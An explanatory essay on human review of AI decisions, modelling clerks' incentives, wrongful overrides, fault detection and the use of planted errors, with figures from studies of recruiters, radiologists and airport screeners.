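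For the benefits office, suppose a clerk's time costs €25 an hour. The 2.4 minutes available for a file then cost €1. If that is also what full effort costs the clerk, one unit in the model is worth €2, and half effort on all 10,000 files would cost the office the following:

| AI error rate | Reward per correct file | Monthly pay | Errors caught | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 | €95,000 | 500 | €190 |
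| 0.5% | €200 | €1,995,000 | 25 | €79,800 |
| 0.1% | €1,000 | €9,995,000 | 5 | €1,999,000 |

Clerks earn almost all of this money for the AI's work. At an error rate of 0.5%, a clerk who approved every file unread would earn an average of €199 a file. Half effort would raise that to €199.50, and the effort would cost the clerk 25 cents.

The calculation assumes that the clerk knows p. A clerk who notices only a fifth of the AI's errors and judges it by those alone would put in a fifth as much effort as one who knew p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds a model in which such misperceptions help determine whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

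In the simple case, effort declines in proportion to the error rate, but it could also stop suddenly. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking. They found that a tiny change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make a rational worker switch between these options. A manager might therefore see workers keep checking carefully through several AI upgrades, then stop after the next.

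### Why cleverer pay schemes do not escape

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. This result covers both a fixed reward per correct file and a reward paid only on files that the employer spot-checks.

The other result covers any scheme that bases pay only on which decisions were correct and never pays less when more are correct. Such schemes include bonuses for passing a threshold or for agreeing with a colleague. The required pay again grows without limit as p approaches zero, because the records of careful and idle reviewers become almost identical, which leaves less and less basis for paying the careful ones more.

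The general result is much weaker than the linear one because its lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the supplier cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, the linear bound rises fivefold, but the general bound rises by only about 30% for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. A clever scheme might therefore remain affordable at realistic error rates. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors, whose frequency does not fall as the AI improves.

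The idea comes from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who named it the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even when a person and a good AI together would produce the best outcome. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises what the worker can earn.

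The preference for a worse AI follows from the simple case. Suppose each uncorrected error costs the benefits office €20,000. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a reward of €20 a file is enough to get full effort from the clerks, who then catch every error. If the AI errs in 0.5% of cases, full effort costs €400 a file, so the office does better to dismiss the clerks and accept errors that cost an average of €100 a file. The worse AI therefore costs the office €80 less per file.

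However, this depends on the model's assumption that reviewers who make a full effort catch every error. If they caught 90%, the worse AI and its reviewers would still get 1% of decisions wrong, twice as many as the better AI gets wrong alone. Even experts miss many rare targets, so few offices should buy a worse system to keep their reviewers attentive.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so each had a right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

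Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications, leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

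| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs relaxed and did worse as a result. They clearly spent less time, but their accuracy was only one percentage point lower, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

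Comparing the recruiters' scores with the AI's own undermines the usual reading more. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI scored 11 points below the AI alone, so they would have done far better to accept every recommendation unread. Collins asks in *Human-AI collaboration* whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel, and on these figures the answer is yes. Even recruiters whose AI was always right, and who knew that it almost always was, overrode it about 15% of the time.

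The incentive account also doesn't fully explain how long recruiters spent on each application. In Dell'Acqua's model, people work hardest when the AI gives them no information, yet recruiters without AI spent ten seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. Those with the AI may have spent some of the extra time reconciling its assessment with their own.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, later tested the effect on people judging whether statements were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgements only slightly less precise. Unlike Dell'Acqua, Agarwal and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's full assessment did better than those who saw a vaguer version or none, though the advantage over a simple three-level signal was negligible. When the AI was confident, people were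 again less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

### Whether money buys checking

If reviewers skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them for accuracy should help, at least while errors are common, but the evidence is mixed.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a task much like a benefits clerk's. They checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. But when participants had to type in the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A few seconds of extra work therefore mattered more than the bonus. An office creates the same disincentive when it makes clerks write a justification for each override but lets them approve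 with one click.

Accuracy bonuses also did not reduce over-reliance or significantly raise accuracy among the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers.

How people are paid seems to affect how they use an AI's answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people classify distorted images, either by accepting an AI's answer or by working out their own. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task in 51% of cases. When part of the reward depended on solving the image themselves, that share fell to 13%, but accuracy also fell, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants had chosen "solve" but entered the AI's answer to collect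 the bonus. A bonus limited to images on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Each participant saw 30 items in the image experiment and ten in the emissions experiment, too few to reproduce an error rate of one in 200. These experiments therefore cannot show whether bonuses fail at that rate, as the model predicts. They do suggest that people respond to the effort a correction takes and to loopholes in a bonus at least as readily as to a reward for being right.

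### Duty and pride

A benefits clerk on a fixed salary earns nothing extra for a correct decision, so R is zero in the model and the clerk never checks anything, even if the AI is wrong half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the radiologists who found 70% of cancers when only about 1% of their cases had one. People evidently check for reasons other than being paid for each correct answer.

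Some of those reasons weaken as the AI improves. Suppose a clerk would give up €200 to spare an applicant a wrong decision. That concern has the same effect as a €200 reward, so the clerk puts in half of full effort when the AI's error rate is 0.5%. At 0.1%, the clerk cares just as much but puts in a tenth of full effort, because each file is less likely to contain a wrong decision.

A sense of duty to read every file doesn't depend on how often the AI errs. Better AI need not reduce the effort of clerks who see their job as reading files, but it probably will reduce the effort of those who see it as catching mistakes. Managers can influence how clerks see the job, though reading is also easier to fake than catching mistakes.

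Pride can instead lead people to rely too little on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rejected an AI's recommendations in favour of their own worse judgements, apparently to protect their image. A proud reviewer may be less likely to approve files unread and more likely to overturn correct decisions.

### When the reviewer is liable

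Yin and colleagues assume that the payment for a file is never negative, so their results do not cover a reviewer who pays for missed errors. Suppose clerks earn no reward but pay a fine F for each error they miss. Their best effort is then Fp, so the fine must be as large as the reward was, €200 at an error rate of 0.5% or €1,000 at 0.1%. Because clerks pay only when they miss an error, the fines at half effort total €5,000 a month at either error rate. The office could compensate them for both the fines and the effort with about €7,500 a month, whereas rewards would cost it almost €2 million at 0.5%.

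An office is unlikely to fine its clerks in this way, but lawsuits, discipline and the threat of dismissal can have a similar effect. In the theoretical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), liability increases the budget for verification, so people check at least as much of the AI's work as before.

Fines work only if missed errors come to light. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal against its refusals. If 5% of the clerks' missed errors came to light, the fine would have to be 20 times as large, or €4,000 at an error rate of 0.5% and €20,000 at 0.1%. A full-time clerk who missed half the errors would face the €20,000 fine about once every ten months. Few clerks could pay it, and dismissal, usually the worst an employer can do, does not become more severe as the AI improves. Errors in an applicant's favour might never come to light.

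Making the reviewer liable also relieves the AI's developer of liability. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor or an architect, who can put effort into double-checking an AI's output. If the professional is liable for harm, they have the right incentive to check. If the developer is liable, the professional checks less carefully than they should, but the developer has a reason to make the AI more accurate. They find that the professional should be liable only when getting someone to check is critical. Once the AI is accurate enough, society can do without checking and gains more by holding the developer liable. They also find an intermediate stage in which better AI can lead professionals to stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

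In the model, the person who is liable also does the checking. If the benefits office is liable instead of its clerks, it has a reason to want careful review but must still get the clerks to do it. It could make checks easier instead of increasing the consequences of a missed error, for example by displaying the payslip next to the AI's figure.

Holding the clerk liable achieves little when the file lacks the evidence needed to spot the error. More effort then barely improves the chance of catching it, so even a large fine leads to almost no extra checking. The clerk becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. If clerks are liable for missed errors but not for wrongful overrides, they can also protect themselves more easily by overturning anything that looks doubtful than by reading carefully.

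## Errors caught against correct decisions overturned

A clerk who overturns every doubtful decision will catch more of the AI's errors, but will also overturn more correct decisions. Review can therefore fail even when reviewers are attentive and willing to change decisions. When the AI is very reliable, they have many chances to make a decision worse, because almost all its decisions are right.

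### The break-even point

Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, h the catch rate, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. If every error is equally bad, review reduces the number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose the clerks catch half of the AI's 50 monthly errors and overturn 0.5% of its 9,950 correct decisions. They fix 25 errors and create about 50, so the office ends the month with about 75 wrong decisions instead of 50. To break even, they could overturn only 0.25% of correct decisions, or one in 400, though most managers would be very happy with 0.5%. Once the supplier cuts the AI's errors to 10 a month, the limit falls to one in 2,000.

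Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, assume that a decision stands whenever the person and the AI agree, and that the AI is the more accurate of the two. They prove that the pair then beats the AI alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. An office can test this condition by rechecking the overrides, without knowing how many errors its clerks missed. Rechecking 75 overrides takes much less work than searching 10,000 files for errors that everyone overlooked.

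Sometimes the number of overrides is enough to show that review increases errors. If the AI makes 50 errors a month, at most 50 overrides can be right, so clerks who change more than 100 decisions a month must be creating more errors than they remove.

Having a colleague check each override can prevent wrong ones with little extra work. If the colleague confirms 90% of the right overrides and 10% of the wrong ones, the office rereads 75 files, keeps 22 or 23 corrections and introduces only five new errors. In practice the colleague would probably find the same files confusing, so the gain would be smaller. A second opinion also isn't enough when the reviewer objects very readily. The clerk in the earlier signal detection example caught 31 errors but also flagged about 450 correct decisions, and the same colleague would let through 28 corrections and 45 new errors.

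### When one kind of error is worse

If the harms differ, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the harm of the error concerned. Suppose the AI refuses 2,000 applications a month and grants 8,000, with the same error rate in both groups, and that a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong grant. The clerks again catch half the errors and overturn 0.5% of correct decisions. Counting a wrong grant as one unit of harm gives these totals:

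| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Harm removed | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 refusals | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 8,000 grants | 20 | 40 | 20 | 200 |

The same clerks do good when they review refusals but considerable damage when they review grants. This favours one-sided rules such as California's on health insurance, which covers only decisions against the patient. How much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong grant is a matter of judgement, though. A wrong grant can also hurt the applicant if the office later demands the money back. If a wrong refusal were less than twice as bad as a wrong grant, reviewing refusals would also do more harm than good.

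### AI alone against AI with a person

Many trials of AI tools compare people with and without the tool, which can't show what the person adds to the AI. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 effects and made both comparisons. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.63 standard deviations. But in the 249 cases where the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the other 121, where people did better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. A highly reliable AI will usually fall in the group where adding a person made results worse.

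Data from seven medical tasks show how this happens. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Campagner and colleagues counted how often the clinician, the AI and the final decision were right, and those counts yield catch rates and wrongful override rates:

| Task | AI alone wrong | AI errors caught | Correct AI answers overturned | Final decision wrong |
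|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 34% |
| Knee scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 17% | 49% | 16% | 22% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 16% |
| Growths in the bowel | 27% | 42% | 5% | 20% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 12% |

The clinicians improved on the AI in the last three tasks, the only ones in which they had been more accurate than the AI before seeing its answer. In the knee study, they caught two-thirds of the AI's errors but still left patients worse off than the AI alone would have.

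Even the lowest override rate in the table, 5.5% before rounding, is about 22 times what the benefits office could tolerate. Clerks who performed like the specialists looking for bowel growths would fix 21 errors a month and create nearly 550 new ones. These figures don't predict how clerks would actually perform, because the clinicians in the table had good reason to overrule AIs that erred in at least one case in six, and because five of the seven AIs were simulated.

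For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants' final answers were right only 81% of the time. Even if they caught none of the AI's errors, they must have rejected about one in ten of its correct answers.

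People do seem to override a system less as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The fall could mean that they were making fewer wrongful overrides or that they were checking less. Patient mortality did not change. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists disagreed 3% of the time. In the benefits office, a 3% override rate would mean 300 changes a month, at least 250 of them wrong.

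### Why people spoil good answers

The best-known explanation comes from a radiology experiment first published in 2023, which used an AI that would now count as old. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that in the main design 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays, seeing the AI's prediction for some and the patient's clinical history for some. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Yet *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that access to the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

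The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent even though both drew on the same image. A clerk makes the second mistake when he reads a smudged figure on a payslip the same way the AI did and takes the agreement as confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can unlearn these habits, cases should go to a person alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a person with the AI's help.

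The clinical history did improve the radiologists' performance, which suggests that reviewers are most useful when they have information the AI lacks. A benefits clerk who can phone an applicant's employer is much more likely to override the AI correctly than one who rereads the documents it has already processed.

A larger randomised trial found a large gap between AI alone and people with AI in writing and analysis. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to do with one of 13 language models or with none. Expert graders marked the results out of seven. On tasks that required no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.5 and people with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. But the models' own answers improved by half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used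 in training, and the best averaged more than 6. People improved the weakest models' work but made the strongest models' work worse, even though a grade of 5 or more would have doubled their pay.

The trial is often relevant to arguments about review, but its participants produced the work themselves with a chatbot rather than reviewing the model's work. They may never have seen the answer the model would have given to the whole task. The flat line for people with AI is also uncertain, because one reader discussing Merali's own summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, observed that it seemed to depend on two outlying models. Merali adds that the experiment was not designed to show why people made the better answers worse.

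### Where people could still help

People can be less accurate than an AI overall and still correctly answer many questions it gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the AI was right and the groups wrong on 15.5%. Replacing all the AI's answers with the groups' would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but replacing only the answers the AI got wrong and the groups got right would have raised it by 12.7 points.

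When groups saw three candidate answers from the AI, they corrected 21% of its errors, compared with 37% when they didn't. They also got fewer questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly (about 16% instead of 24%). The two changes nearly cancelled out. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause.

The more accurate an AI is relative to people, the less their review can add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the AI was right 69% of the time and groups of people 50%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The study mostly left out tasks on which the AI was nearly perfect, because combining answers could gain little there, but Xu and colleagues did collect answers to one such set of factual questions. The AI got 98.3% right and groups of people 81.7%, so letting the people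 overrule the AI whenever they disagreed would have raised the error rate about elevenfold, from 1.7% to 18.3%.

Reviewing a benefits decision should be easier than answering a trivia question, since the evidence is in the file and a clerk who overrides the decision can cite it. If the clerks change a decision only when a document contradicts it, they may well overturn fewer than one correct decision in 400. No study described here measured a rate that low, so an office would have to measure its own.

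### Faults that produce many errors at once

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are spread over time. An AI that decides benefits applications might make two or three mistakes a day for a year, then start misreading every applicant's weekly wage as a monthly one after a software update. Defenders of human review usually argue that a person would notice such a change.

Clustering alone does not change the break-even point. If clerks catch half of all errors and overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, the year-end totals are the same whether the errors arrive evenly or all in one week. But clustering should make errors easier to catch, because the low-prevalence effect weakens when errors become common. A clerk who recognises a pattern can also get the office to stop the system, which prevents errors that clerks would have missed when reviewing decisions one by one.

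The second effect could outweigh all the harm that review does. Suppose the faulty update adds 60 errors a day, and that without review the office would learn of it only from complaints, after 60 working days and 3,600 wrong decisions. A clerk who raised the alarm after five days would prevent 3,300 of those decisions. By comparison, at a wrongful override rate of 0.5%, the clerks overturn about 600 correct decisions a year.

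A fault of this kind occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did.

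Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, and about 30% otherwise, so they were evidently responding to something other than the displayed score. The recalculated score is only a prediction, but the investigations support the workers' judgement. More than half of the underrated calls they sent on led the agency to open a case, compared with 15% of the others in that band. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

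The workers corrected many of the fault's effects without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the original records. It probably helped that the workers could still hear the caller's account and open the correct records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Clerks hired after the benefits AI arrived would lack that experience, and a screen that showed only the AI's reading of the payslip would hide the evidence of a misreading.

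The heart-sound experiment produced a similar result under worse conditions. After the first ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, then 50%, and in the last ten it was wrong every time. Participants' final answers on those last ten were still right 58% of the time, so they corrected more than half of the AI's errors. But only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had deteriorated, and only 18 did so when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly. Participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer were less accurate after seeing it than before.

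If each of three clerks independently had the same one-in-eight chance of noticing a fault unprompted, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about a third. Clerks in a real office would have weeks to notice a fault instead of 30 recordings, but the fault would probably be subtler than an AI that is always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician under time pressure, because they can monitor results across many patients.

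A person can notice a large fault without reading every file. If a fault causes 60 extra errors among 500 decisions a day, a clerk who reads 50 decisions at random would come across about six of those errors. Both that clerk and one who reads everything could miss a fault confined to a rare kind of application.

### When the reported error rate is wrong

All these calculations depend on p, the AI's error rate, which the office usually learns from the supplier. Suppose the supplier reports 0.5%, but the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. Clerks who catch half the errors and overturn 0.5% of correct decisions would then fix 100 errors a month and create 49. A manager who believed the supplier would see 149 overrides, conclude that at most 50 could be right, and tell the clerks to stop interfering. Only a recheck of the overrides would reveal that 100 of them were correct and that the supplier's figure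 was too low.

Clerks may reach the manager's conclusion themselves. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had read that the AI was 96% accurate. As the AI's performance declined, those who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in their first judgements, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

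The reported error rate can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Shi and colleagues found that people had much more to add on questions about deception by AI systems than on questions about bias and fairness, where the AI was often right and the people wrong. In the benefits office, suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the AI gets 25 of their cases wrong and 25 of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still 0.5%. The same clerks as before would fix 12 or 13 errors a month and create two in the self-employed cases, while in the rest they would fix 12 or 13 and create 47. The office would do best to have its clerks review only the self-employed applicants' files, but it would first have to find out that the AI does badly on them, which the supplier's average doesn't show.

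## Planting known errors to keep reviewers checking

An office can make errors more common in its clerks' queue by planting wrong decisions there. Clerks who know about this have reason to expect an error on any given day, and the office learns how many of the planted errors they catch. Airports already do something similar with X-ray images. Psychologists have also tested the idea, and they call the planted cases probe trials or catch trials.

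### The method step by step

In the benefits office, it could work like this:

1. The office decides how many errors to plant. With 200 a month among the 10,000 real files, a full-time clerk meets about four planted errors a day and one real one. Error prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, and the extra files take about eight hours a month to review.
2. It makes the plants resemble the AI's real failures. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answer in a case with a known right answer, or reusing old cases in which the AI made a mistake and a person corrected it.
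3. It mixes the plants into the queue at random. Clerks may know that plants exist, but nothing marks an individual file as one.
4. It stops every planted decision from taking effect, whether or not the clerk catches it.
5. It tells the clerk straight afterwards that the file was a plant and, if the clerk approved it, what was wrong.
6. It records the share of plants that each clerk catches.

Unlike override statistics, the share of planted errors a clerk catches can show whether review is nominal, because the office knows how many errors it planted. A full-time clerk handles about 80 planted errors a month. A clerk who catches 40 of them probably has an underlying catch rate between 39% and 61%, clearly better than someone who approves every file unread and so catches none. The catch rate doesn't cover wrongful overrides, so the office still has to recheck overrides separately.

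### Fictional threats in real luggage

The best-established version is Threat Image Projection (TIP), which many countries require at airports. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. The fourth step is easy here because the weapon exists only on the screen.

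EU rules on TIP took effect in February 2008. The text on the legal website Lexploria calls for a minimum and a maximum share of images with fictional threats. Agence Europe reported that the rules also required regular updates to the image library and a review of the criteria at least every two years. In the UK, the Department for Transport publishes a list of the libraries approved for screening equipment.

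*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum TIP score must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. In the United States, the federal audit office, GAO, found that airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing results limited how far the security agency could use the data to improve training.

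Some evidence suggests that TIP improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites earlier research which found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But US rules keep the system's performance data secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large the effect is or which settings work best.

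The planted images are often unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of its TIP images. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, either because the software had merged the pictures badly or because no terrorist would have put the weapon there, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was in a bag.

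Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictional threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overestimate how many real threats screeners would find. However, screeners with better TIP scores also do better in certification tests. A benefits office could likewise use planted errors to compare its clerks, but it should not assume that the clerks catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones.

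One remedy is to combine the images of the bag and the threat in advance and have someone check the result. This works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. A similar method would suit an office whose clerks never meet the applicants, although a clerk who phoned an applicant's employer might discover that the planted case had closed a year earlier.

### Probes in a search for letters

Mark Becker and colleagues tested probe trials in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays, which came without feedback. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, in which a red circle marked any T after the student answered. Some students got these trials in a single batch, with a T in half of them, while others got them scattered among the real displays, with a T in every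 one. Both arrangements improved detection of the real Ts by similar amounts without increasing false alarms.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the real displays. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. Detection improved more for letters that appeared in more of the probes. When every probe contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Planting only misread payslips might therefore not make an office's clerks any better at spotting a mistake about a foreign pension.

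The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Overall, probes raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. When there was no target, the students looked at 16 or 17 of the 24 items with or without probes, so probes did not make them search more thoroughly. But they looked first at items that resembled the more frequently probed letter, and the share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. A clerk who responded in the same way would turn to the payslip sooner but would not read more of the file.

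The fourth experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Of 81 students, 38 got no feedback on the probes and so could not tell them apart from real displays. Across both groups, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

They still recommend feedback. The letter that appeared in 20% of the probes became easier to find only for students who got feedback, although that gain was barely significant. Students without feedback missed about 30% of the probes, and a target that goes unnoticed cannot make targets seem more common. Feedback matters more in an office where clerks catch only 20% of errors. They would miss four in five planted errors and, unless someone told them, might go on believing that the AI hardly ever fails.

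These experiments used many more plants than an office is likely to want. Plants made up one trial in six in the first experiment and one in four in the others. To reach one in four, the benefits office would have to plant more than 3,300 files a month, which would take its clerks about 133 hours to review. Real targets were also far more common in the experiments than the AI's errors are in the office. The results do not show whether four plants a day would help a clerk who meets one real error in 200 files.

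### When detections and false alarms rise together

Becker's students rarely mistook an L for a T, so probes had little chance to cause false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less favourable result. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether one radiologist shown planted cancers could do better than two shown none, for the same amount of work.

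Chen and Howe's participants, mostly students, searched noisy images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. In the version with a single first reader, Chen and Howe added enough planted targets to raise the overall share to 44%. They told participants about the plants because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. When the target was a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour, participants probably found more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants were no better at distinguishing targets from background, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

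These estimates are rough because there were only seven pairs of first readers. The comparison was also demanding, because the plants had to make up for the loss of a second reader, so it does not show that a single reader gains nothing from plants. An easier version of the task, with letters as targets, produced weak evidence of a real improvement. Chen and Howe suggest that plants are more useful when people can easily recognise a target when they see it. That would make plants more promising for catching misread payslips than for checking judgements about whether an applicant has made reasonable efforts to find work.

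In the signal detection model of the benefits clerk, extra false alarms can cancel the gain from planting errors. Suppose planting leads the clerk who has a d' of 2 and treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad to behave as if 2.5% of the AI's decisions were wrong. The clerk then catches 10 real errors but flags 23 correct decisions. If every flag changed the outcome, the office would end the month with 63 wrong decisions, compared with 49 without planting.

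Planting errors therefore helps if clerks object too rarely, or if it leads them to look in the right places. If clerks already object as often as they should, making them readier to object does harm. Becker's results suggest that planted errors can direct attention usefully. But he and his colleagues treated false alarm rates of 1% or 2% as very low, and those rates would be far above the benefits office's break-even point of one false alarm per 400 correct decisions.

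Instead of planting errors, managers could try to make them seem common by telling clerks that they miss more than they do. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested this on people without medical training who searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, the researchers told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%, both invented figures. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with a cancer from those without. They also reported putting in less effort than participants who got flattering feedback.

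In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues also told people that they raised false alarms on about 16% of healthy images, compared with 5% for most people. False alarms were again higher than without feedback, and misses did not fall significantly. Criticising clerks for both missed errors and needless queries might therefore lead them to raise more needless queries without catching more errors.

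Honest encouragement gave better results in some experiments by the same researchers. People who read a passage about the importance of finding cancers and the harm of a wrong diagnosis missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, without a significant rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers. Each group had only 20 people. They took part in a single session, so the passage might lose its effect on a clerk who read it every morning for a year. But an office could try it for almost no money and without deceiving anyone.

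### Paying for planted errors

Planting also offers a way round the problem that paying for accuracy becomes ruinously expensive as errors become rare. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. Let r be the share of cases that are plants and b the bonus. With effort e and its cost defined as before, the reviewer's expected gain per case is

r × b × e − e²/2

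The reviewer therefore does best by choosing e = rb, up to a maximum of 1. This choice does not depend on the AI's error rate, because the employer has replaced that rate with a planting rate the employer controls.

With r = 2% and b = 25, effort is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, or half the maximum. The reviewer catches half the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.02 × 0.5 × 25 = 0.25 per case, twice the effort cost of 0.125.

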